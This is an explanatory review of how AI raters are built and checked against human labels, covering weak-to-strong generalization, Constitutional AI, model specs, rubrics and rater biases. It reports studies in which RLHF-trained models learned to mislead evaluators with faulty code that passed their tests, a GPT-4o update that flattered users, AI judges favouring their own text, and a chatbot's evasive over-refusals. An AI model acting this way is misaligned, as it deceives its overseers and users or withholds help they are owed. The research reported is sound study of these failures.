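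The explanations helped most, while the logs often made the predictions worse. The setup the researchers recommend uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, with eight explained judgments. It predicted 58.1% of choices about harmlessness and 55.8% about helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points more than the same model with no examples. The AI rater was learning something about the individual, because examples from the person whose choices were being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, averaged over all the setups.

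Across the setups, the method was not statistically significantly better than always predicting the label that the person used most often. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, it predicted their label correctly about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. Annotators who often departed from the consensus were also harder to predict. An AI rater of this kind is therefore least useful for the people whose views a pooled label already leaves out.

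Developers with thousands of human labels can fit the AI rater to them more closely. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) did this with soft prompt tuning in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. They placed 32 trainable lists of numbers in front of the ordinary prompt, and the model processed them as if they were words. Training adjusted only these numbers, not the model itself, until the model's ratings matched the average of three annotators. The training data were 9,615 shopping chatbot replies that the annotators had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization.

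Tuning raised all four models' agreement with people on all three qualities. The best model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, agreed with the annotators more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, neither of which was tuned. Some of the improvement had little to do with human habits. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 partly reversed the toxicity scale, and flipping its ratings changed its agreement score from −0.54 to 0.39 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Giving it the annotators' full written guidelines, with no training, raised the score to 0.64.

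When the researchers removed the written instructions, the tuned Qwen model did slightly better. The 32 lists of numbers had apparently captured the whole task, but in a form nobody can read. Janusko and colleagues say they can't separate what the numbers encode about toxicity from what they encode about these annotators. A developer would have no obvious way to keep the annotators' pass mark while dropping one of their biases. On a different toxicity dataset, the tuned models agreed with people less than they had on the first, but still more than the untuned models did, so they had learned more than the quirks of one set of labels.

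A close fit to human labels can also go out of date. In *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers repeatedly rewrote an AI rater's prompt to fit human scores as new chatbot replies came in. After 214 replies, they abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring replies, and the advantage over the original prompt shrank in all 12 setups they tested. On one type of stream of replies, a GPT-based rater with a repeatedly rewritten rubric went from 58% less error than the original prompt to 12% more. Further rewriting brought it back to 25% less by the end.

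The replies had changed, but the human standard hadn't. The rewritten prompts probably reflected features of the earlier mix of replies, such as how often a high score was correct, although Kleinkop and colleagues say their experiments don't establish the cause. The researchers also gave the system an immediate human score for every reply, which few developers could afford.

### When does a strong model copy the flaws in its labels?

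Training an AI rater to match human labels rewards it for repeating people's mistakes. But because the labels are mostly right, a capable model might learn the task itself and ignore some of the errors.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using weak models in place of fallible people. They fine-tuned much stronger models on the weak models' labels and tested them against the correct answers. A perfect copy of a weak model would have scored the same as that model, but the strong models consistently scored higher.

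*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) explains their measure, "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong model's ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap. With ordinary fine-tuning, the strong models in Burns and colleagues' experiments remained far below their ceiling. The researchers got better results by also rewarding the student for confident answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor's labels. With this addition, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

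Later work tries to explain which errors a student copies. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze a simplified learner and divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it isn't. In the simplest case, with error measured as an average of squares:

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = representable part + A

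A student model copies the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It therefore beats its supervisor only when the part it filters out is larger than the error it would make even with perfect labels. This means that a rater's accuracy doesn't determine how well a student will learn from it. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other.

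The mathematics covers only linear learners, which language models are not, but the idea helps explain why a reward model is most likely to pick up consistent biases that show in the text. Some raters tend to choose whichever answer they see first. A reward model scores each answer separately and has no information about the order, so this habit should mostly average out if the order is random. A rater's preference for long answers is more likely to survive training because the reward model can learn from the length of each answer.

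Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed small image-processing networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) says the usual explanations for why students beat their supervisors include early stopping, the student's greater capacity, and stronger limits on how closely it can fit the labels. A developer who trains an AI rater to match human labels as closely as possible may remove some of these protections.

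Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, connect the student's improvement to its "misfit", a measure of how far its predictions differ from the supervisor's. A student with no misfit has reproduced its supervisor's predictions and can't have improved on them. But misfit doesn't guarantee improvement, since a student can also depart from correct labels.

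It is unclear how far the results from weak models apply to people. GPT-4 may be unable to predict the errors of a GPT-2-level model with much accuracy, but human misconceptions and tastes are common in the text that language models learn from, so a strong model may predict and copy them much more easily. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a related case where both the supervisor and the data contain a systematic bias, such as one tied to a demographic group. It proposes retraining the student on only the examples it is most confident about. That could fail if the student has become confident in the bias itself.

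Comparing several raters doesn't solve this problem either, because their disagreements can't reveal an error that all the raters share. Li and Cai prove a version of this. They construct two situations in which the raters' labels and the students trained on them are identical but the correct answers differ, so a rater worth learning from in one is harmful in the other. Only labels known to be accurate can distinguish the two situations. In their model, the number of accurate labels needed to decide how much to trust each rater depends on how many raters there are and doesn't grow with the size of the student.

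## What happens when AI labels follow written principles?

Developers can give an AI rater a written standard to apply instead of having it copy people's labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method at Anthropic to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harm. Their "constitution" consisted of two lists of 16 short principles, one for revising answers and one for comparing them, plus a few worked examples. The researchers wrote the principles themselves, in a way they call "fairly ad hoc".

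### Critique, revision and comparison

The researchers started with a chatbot they had trained through RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. One prompt asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the chatbot recommended an app. They then asked it to point out what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. The chatbot replied that hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy, and its new answer advised against hacking the wifi.

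The researchers had the model critique and rewrite its answer four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, picking a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did almost as well when asked to rewrite without a critique, so the improvement didn't depend much on accurate critiques.

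The next stage resembled RLHF, with an AI rater in place of human raters. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The rater then read the conversation, both answers and one randomly chosen principle, and picked an answer. Under one principle, it picked the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities the rater assigned to the two answers as graded labels.

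In some runs, the researchers had the rater reason in writing before it chose. This pushed the probabilities it gave as labels close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 99% trains the reward model to score one answer about 4.6 points above the other, while a label of 60% trains it toward a gap of only 0.4. Without the limit, the trained chatbots gave more extreme responses.

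The researchers trained a single reward model on the AI rater's 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. The model therefore imitated crowdworkers on helpfulness but not on harmlessness.

### Why the researchers stopped copying evasive answers

Anthropic's previous chatbot had learned to be helpful and harmless from human labels. It often met sensitive questions with a canned reply such as "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable message it could keep doing so for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues say this happened because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages.

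The crowdworkers did what the researchers asked, which was to choose the more harmless answer, and a reply with no content is completely harmless. Such a reply also counted as completely harmless on the measure behind RLAIF's 88% harmless rate. The researchers think the format may have contributed too, since workers had to pick the more harmful answer at each step of a conversation.

The researchers now wanted a chatbot that would still refuse harmful requests but explain why. An AI rater that matched the old human harmlessness labels would have kept rewarding evasive answers, so they dropped those labels and relied on the principles. They report that the resulting chatbot was "virtually never evasive".

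The researchers also changed the instructions for the crowdworkers who compared the finished chatbots. They asked workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent answer over the evasive one when both were about equally harmless. Under the old instructions, workers might have marked the new chatbot down for the behavior the researchers were trying to produce. With the revised instructions, workers judged the new chatbot more harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness labels.

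That result is hard to interpret, because the new instructions applied only to these final tests. The researchers had trained the rival chatbot on human labels collected before those instructions, so they graded it by a standard it wasn't trained to meet. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The researchers also scored harmfulness from 0 to 4, using a model fitted to human ratings, and on this scale both kinds of chatbot became less harmful during training. To learn how much the AI rater itself contributed, they would have needed a third chatbot, trained on human labels collected under the new instructions.

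The reason for overruling the crowdworkers also differs from the reason in the dead-link example, where the workers had made a factual mistake. Workers who preferred a canned refusal had correctly answered the researchers' question, but the researchers later decided it was the wrong question. If labels are meant to extend the designers' judgment, the designers were entitled to change that judgment. But people could have applied the new standard too, as the workers in the final tests did. The AI rater's advantage was that the researchers could change the standard by editing a few sentences, without collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

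Departing from the old labels also caused a new problem. With too much training, the chatbot became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreacting and accusing the user. This seemed to help, though they judged the improvement by reading samples rather than measuring it.

### How much should the principles spell out?

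If a few principles can replace tens of thousands of labels, a single principle might be enough. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wrote four principles for each of five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and trained a reward model on AI labels based on those principles. They trained another on labels from an AI rater whose only instruction was, roughly, to choose what is best for humanity.

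The reward model based on the general principle was slightly worse at discouraging the traits, but it detected ordinary harmful content better than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers found the final chatbot almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with a more specific constitution. However, only the largest models could work from the general principle, and detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

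A one-line principle leaves nearly every decision to the AI rater. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model will fill in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so it may favor views that are common in that data, and the developer may not notice before release. Kundu and colleagues warn that a very short constitution leaves "important normative questions" to a model nobody can inspect well. A rater with such a constitution is arguably still imitating people, but they are the writers of its training text instead of a few dozen contractors.

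The more that written principles spell out, the more it matters who writes them. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), members of the public proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on them. The resulting principles have a better claim to authority than a list written by Anthropic's staff would. But four of the researchers had to turn the statements into principles that a model could use, and a majority vote can still go against a minority who must live with the result.

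Someone also has to decide which principles to keep. *C3AI* (2025) started with 58 of Anthropic's principles and chose 15 for training, using a statistical method and 300 conversations about harm.

### Constitutions and model specifications in 2026

Leading developers now publish much longer documents. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, but keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* page still described the document as "the final authority on our vision for Claude". The company aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it, and promises to be open about where Claude's behavior falls short.

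When a lab follows written principles, its developers should correct any label that conflicts with them, whether the label came from a person or a model. This rule works only if readers can agree on what the principles require.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found that AI raters often disagree. They studied OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed public document of its kind at the time. They used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. They gave three AI raters the full Model Spec and 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models, and asked whether each answer complied.

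Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5% for o3. Each pair of raters agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42.

A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the Model Spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. Another user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved the refusal, citing a passage that lets an assistant push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected because the Model Spec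 allows a model to transform text that the user provides.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to raters reading the text differently, not to raters overlooking something. No rater was the strictest in every case, so adjusting each rater's pass mark wouldn't remove the disagreement. The requests were deliberately difficult, and raters would probably agree more often about everyday ones. Newer raters might also do better, but greater ability seems unlikely to settle the homeschool case, where both raters understood what the answer left out.

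A written standard can also be too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused, and the raters judged every answer compliant. This difference is much like the one between a canned refusal and an explained one, and a developer who cares about it has to write it into the standard.

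### Do people agree about what a policy requires?

Human readers have the same difficulty. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. Two people each read 120 conversations and the company's policy, and independently judged whether the agent had complied. They agreed on 65%. They then met, decided not to count a misstep if the agent had corrected it by the end, and each judged all the conversations again.

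Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was still only 0.31, because both readers were now calling more conversations compliant and would have agreed on about 63% by chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low kappa, since it was 0.69 when the same two people judged whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly. The sample was small, and Im chose it partly to cover cases that divided automated evaluators, so it may have been unusually hard. One reader was the study's author and the other worked at the same organization, so they were, if anything, likely to read a policy more alike than strangers would.

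The two readers settled their remaining differences in a meeting, and Im used the final labels to test AI raters. An older, small model, GPT-4.1 mini, matched 67.2% of the compliance labels without seeing the policy and 67.1% after reading it. A rater that called every conversation compliant would have matched 68.8%. (These figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations in the study.)

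In 11 of the conversations, the agent had made a change that the readers agreed it should not have made, such as canceling a booking against the policy. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, with or without the policy. The strongest model tested passed six without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but also most of the conversations that people had judged correct. How strictly a model should apply a policy is a separate design choice from whether to give it the policy.

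### Turning human labels into principles

A written standard can also serve imitation. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, started with people's choices and worked back to principles that could explain them. Formally, they look for the constitution c that maximizes

agreement(original labels, labels an AI rater gives when following c)

with no more than a fixed number of principles. A language model reads each pair of answers and suggests reasons for the person's choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each one points to the answer people chose. The most successful suggestions become the constitution.

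The researchers reversed a set of human choices, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o matched 27% of these reversed labels with no constitution and 66% with a constitution based on only 65 comparisons. A few written sentences were enough to make the model choose against its usual preferences. This is useful to a developer with an unusual standard, but a model that follows instructions this closely will also apply a bad standard. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same kind of constitution.

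Developers can read written principles, unlike the numbers that soft prompt tuning produces. If one principle favors long answers, they can delete it and keep the rest. This lets them copy some human conventions and drop others.

However, a list of principles may miss much of what drives people's choices. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, improved the method and applied it to Anthropic's human comparisons for harmlessness. The extracted principles reproduced about 61% of 500 choices that the method hadn't seen. Irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, reproduced 57%. On comparisons generated from five known principles, the method reproduced up to 94%.

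The figure for real choices may be low because many of those choices are too inconsistent for any set of principles to predict, rather than because the principles were poor. Anthropic's own researchers had often disagreed with its crowdworkers.

### Who should write the rubric?

A constitution applies to every request, whereas a rubric can list what a good answer to a particular request needs. An AI rater checks the answer against each item, and the result can be used as a reward in training. Writing a rubric by hand for every training prompt would be expensive, so the AI rater often writes the rubric itself.

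*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by AI models. It used 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each labelled with the answer people preferred. For each request, experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions without seeing the answers. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the preferred answer 84.9% of the time with these human rubrics, 57.8% with rubrics it wrote itself, and 38.8% with no rubric. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also gained more than 20 percentage points when they used human rubrics instead of their own.

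To find out whether the trouble lay in the rubrics or in how models apply them, the researchers gave both kinds to people as well. Two experienced annotators and a Gemini model judged 100 of the pairs:

| Rater | Human-written rubrics | Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the rubrics lowered accuracy by 31 points for people and 29 for Gemini. Replacing people with Gemini lowered it by only seven to nine points, some of which could be chance in a sample this small. On these pairs, the choice of rubric mattered far more than who applied it. Using more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o mini's accuracy slipped from 48.0% to 46.8% when it went from four generated rubrics per request to 32.

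"Accuracy" here means matching the human label, so the 61% shows that generated rubrics lead raters to choices that differ from the human labels, but it can't show by itself that those choices are worse. The experts who wrote the human rubrics hadn't seen the answers, so they couldn't have fitted the rubrics to them. But they may well have shared conventions with the people who supplied the labels, such as the view that an assistant should ask before it guesses. Human rubrics would then score higher even if the generated ones were just as reasonable.

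The researchers looked for difficult pairs, including ones in which the rejected answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That probably explains why DeepSeek scored well below the 50% expected by chance. Generated rubrics may do much better on ordinary requests.

In some examples, a reader can judge the rubrics without relying on the label. One user wanted a program to translate every possible query from one database language to another. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge that this was unrealistic, while the generated one required particular programming tools the user had never mentioned. The human rubric was better on the facts, because the rejected answer claimed to handle all cases but didn't, which a programmer could confirm by testing it.

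Another user wrote only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing interest rate, while the generated rubric rewarded an answer that assumed 3%. Inventing a rate could mislead the user, but someone in a hurry might prefer an estimate that clearly stated the assumption. A third request asked for a lurid description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric required a refusal, while the generated rubric required the details. Whether to refuse depends on policy, and Gemini wrote its rubric from the request alone. Across safety requests, human rubrics raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the labels from below 30% to about 90%.

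A developer could give the model general criteria before it writes each rubric. CheckEval, one of the methods in the benchmark, does this with criteria that people have selected. It recovered 53.8% of the items in the human rubrics, more than any of the four other methods. But when DeepSeek judged the answers using CheckEval, its judgments matched 53.8% of the human labels, compared with 57.8% for a method that had recovered fewer items.

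## Which differences are human errors and which are AI errors?

To call a person's or an AI rater's choice an error, a researcher needs a standard independent of both, such as a fact anyone can look up or a test a program has to pass. Researchers have checked people and AI raters against such standards and found that both make systematic mistakes.

### Confident wording

People seem to notice fewer factual errors when a text sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to write some "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others cautiously. Crowdworkers marked each text for several kinds of errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

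The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers. This gap was wider for assertive text and narrower for cautious text. The crowdworkers found more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written in the models' ordinary style, while the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers admit that their own marks are an imperfect standard, since they had predicted that assertive wording would mislead people.

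In another experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts and a different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would penalize such refusals more than factual errors.

Crowdworkers also found it hard to judge factual accuracy separately from a reply's other qualities. Hosking and colleagues included some replies that models had written for a different request. These were irrelevant but no less accurate than other replies, and the instructions said to judge accuracy regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still rated them as less accurate, which looks like the halo effect.

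### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user who is mistaken. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

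P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Here φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap between the two scores split into a part for each feature. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

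No single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. These results don't show that people were making errors, because a reply should agree with a user who is right.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that explained why the user was wrong and one that convincingly agreed. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also became less reliable on harder misconceptions, and it scored the false reply higher for 45% of the hardest ones.

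This was a severe test because the false replies were far more persuasive than usual. The researchers generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. But the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who did might find agreement even more attractive.

Later work suggests that people comparing replies reward agreement less uniformly than this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

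| Source of human choices | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's crowdworkers favored agreement mainly where it was deserved. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies to their own prompts, strongly preferred agreement, even with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries, slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims.

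Who the raters are and what they are asked to do therefore seem to matter a great deal. People judging replies to their own prompts may prefer agreement, although the datasets differ in many other ways. The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of test examples. But whether a moral claim is invalid is partly a matter of judgment, so this standard is less independent than a list of factual misconceptions.

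### Beliefs about what the model can do

A rater's choice can also depend on a mistaken belief about the system being trained. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road, but a car that learns this preference and drives imperfectly may go over the edge.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group of participants watched a simulated car drive well, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally in both clips, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

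Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The study concerned driving, so we don't know how much such beliefs affect ratings of text.

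The researchers also bounded the harm a wrong belief could do in a simplified setting. If a labeler misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system's expected total reward can fall short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 could reduce expected total reward by up to 10.

Preferring the cautious clip isn't a mistake if the car drives badly. But an AI rater that copies this preference may keep applying it after the car has improved. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing labelers how the current system performs as training proceeds, so that their labels would continue to reflect what it can do.

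### What training does with raters' errors

Training can make these errors more common, because a model that learns from a reward tends to produce whatever scores well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program and people had ten minutes to test it.

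People approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. People also became worse at catching mistakes. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one based on Chatbot Arena choices. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30% to 48%.

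The programs suggest how this happened. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. The trained model wrote some faulty programs that passed every test the human evaluators came up with. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

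In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems with the passage task. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how correct it sounded. The model being trained saw only a shortened passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate lacked the information needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions.

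They reran the version with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer language model, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two versions.

In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend leaving out the passage. They say the setup represents a realistic kind of weak supervision, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. This fairly describes some human raters, but the original paper presented its method as standard practice and didn't mention the missing passages.

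The passage result is therefore best read as an example of what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the facts. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is more reliable. Some of its prompts were also cut short, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

ChatGPT has had a similar problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

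The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Its account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. But if users tend to like flattery, it will look like an improvement in a trial that measures what they like.

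### Order and length biases in AI raters

Order bias in an AI rater is easy to test for, because swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality. The usual correction is to average the rater's judgments over both orders. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, applied this correction to 50 openly available models on eight sets of human comparisons. It raised average agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%.

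However, the correction lowered agreement on one of the eight sets, the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, in which the answer that looks better is actually worse. Agreement fell from 48.3% to 45.6%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Order bias had been hiding part of a bias toward longer answers, because length could not affect the verdicts that order decided.

The models often had better information than their verdicts showed. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier to predict the human label from a model's internal activity. It was right 84.6% of the time on the same adversarial pairs, and 68.6% after they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. But the classifier learns to predict what people chose, so if its training labels reward confident errors, it could learn to favor them too.

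### Do abler AI raters favor their own text less?

An AI rater may also favor its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reported a marked self-preference in GPT-4, now an old model. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answer may actually be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues warn in *Beyond the Surface* that simply comparing the scores a model gives itself with those it gives others mixes up bias and quality.

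Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (June 2026) reported that, in a study of 20 models, smarter models weren't fairer judges of their own work. In the study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had the models answer 100 prompts and used two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score every answer. They then looked only at pairs of answers whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten.

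Each model compared its own answers with answers of about the same quality from the other models, in both orders. It also compared pairs of other models' answers, with one of the two designated in advance as the target. The measure of bias is a simple difference:

self-preference = share of pairs where it picks its own answer in both orders − share where it picks the target in both orders

The second share allows for how often the model sticks with any answer when the order changes. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a self-preference of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, a lean of about 23 points against its own writing. In all, eight models favored their own answers, nine leaned against them, and three showed no significant lean either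 way.

Greater ability didn't reliably make the models fairer. Thirteen of them picked the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favored their own text by more than eight points, four were biased against it by more than eight, and three were closer to neutral. Tech Times adds that greater ability may make the bias worse, but these results are weaker evidence for that claim, since able models fell at both extremes.

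The study also relied on AI raters to decide which answers were equally good. If GPT-5 and Gemini undervalued a model's answers, that model would seem biased toward its own answers even when it was right to prefer them. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers, mostly close cases, by quality, and their groupings agreed with the AI scores on 79.8% of pairs. That is reasonable support for the scores, but it leaves room for error. The study is also limited because none of its 20 models is among today's leaders.

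A stronger model may be a better rater overall but still be poor at catching its own mistakes. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, reports that stronger models judge more accurately in general but lose more accuracy on questions they answered wrongly. A developer who looks only at the overall score could miss this, because a strong model gets fewer questions wrong.

Models can favor their own text even when the authors' names are removed. Mahbub and Feng note in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that leading models can recognize their own unlabeled text. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias, but more thorough paraphrasing could undo the improvement, so style is probably only part of what the models respond to.

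Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased models to make separate choices on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, whereas asking the models to reason before choosing sometimes increased it slightly.

An AI rater may also favor related models. Tech Times describes "preference leakage", in which a rater gives higher scores to a model trained on text written by the rater itself, by an ancestor or descendant of the rater, or by another model in its family. Yang and colleagues say their measurements can't fully separate a rater's preference for related models from its preference for itself.

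### Which biases survive when AI labels match human ones?

People, the AI rater or both may have a bias, and the effect of matching human labels depends on who has it. When two answers are equally good and one is longer only because it repeats itself, an unbiased rater has no reason to choose the longer one more than half the time. The invented numbers below show what would happen if training made the AI rater match people exactly.

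| Who favors length | People choose the longer answer | AI rater chooses it before training | AI rater chooses it after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and the AI rater | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only people | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Only the AI rater | 50% | 60% | 50% |

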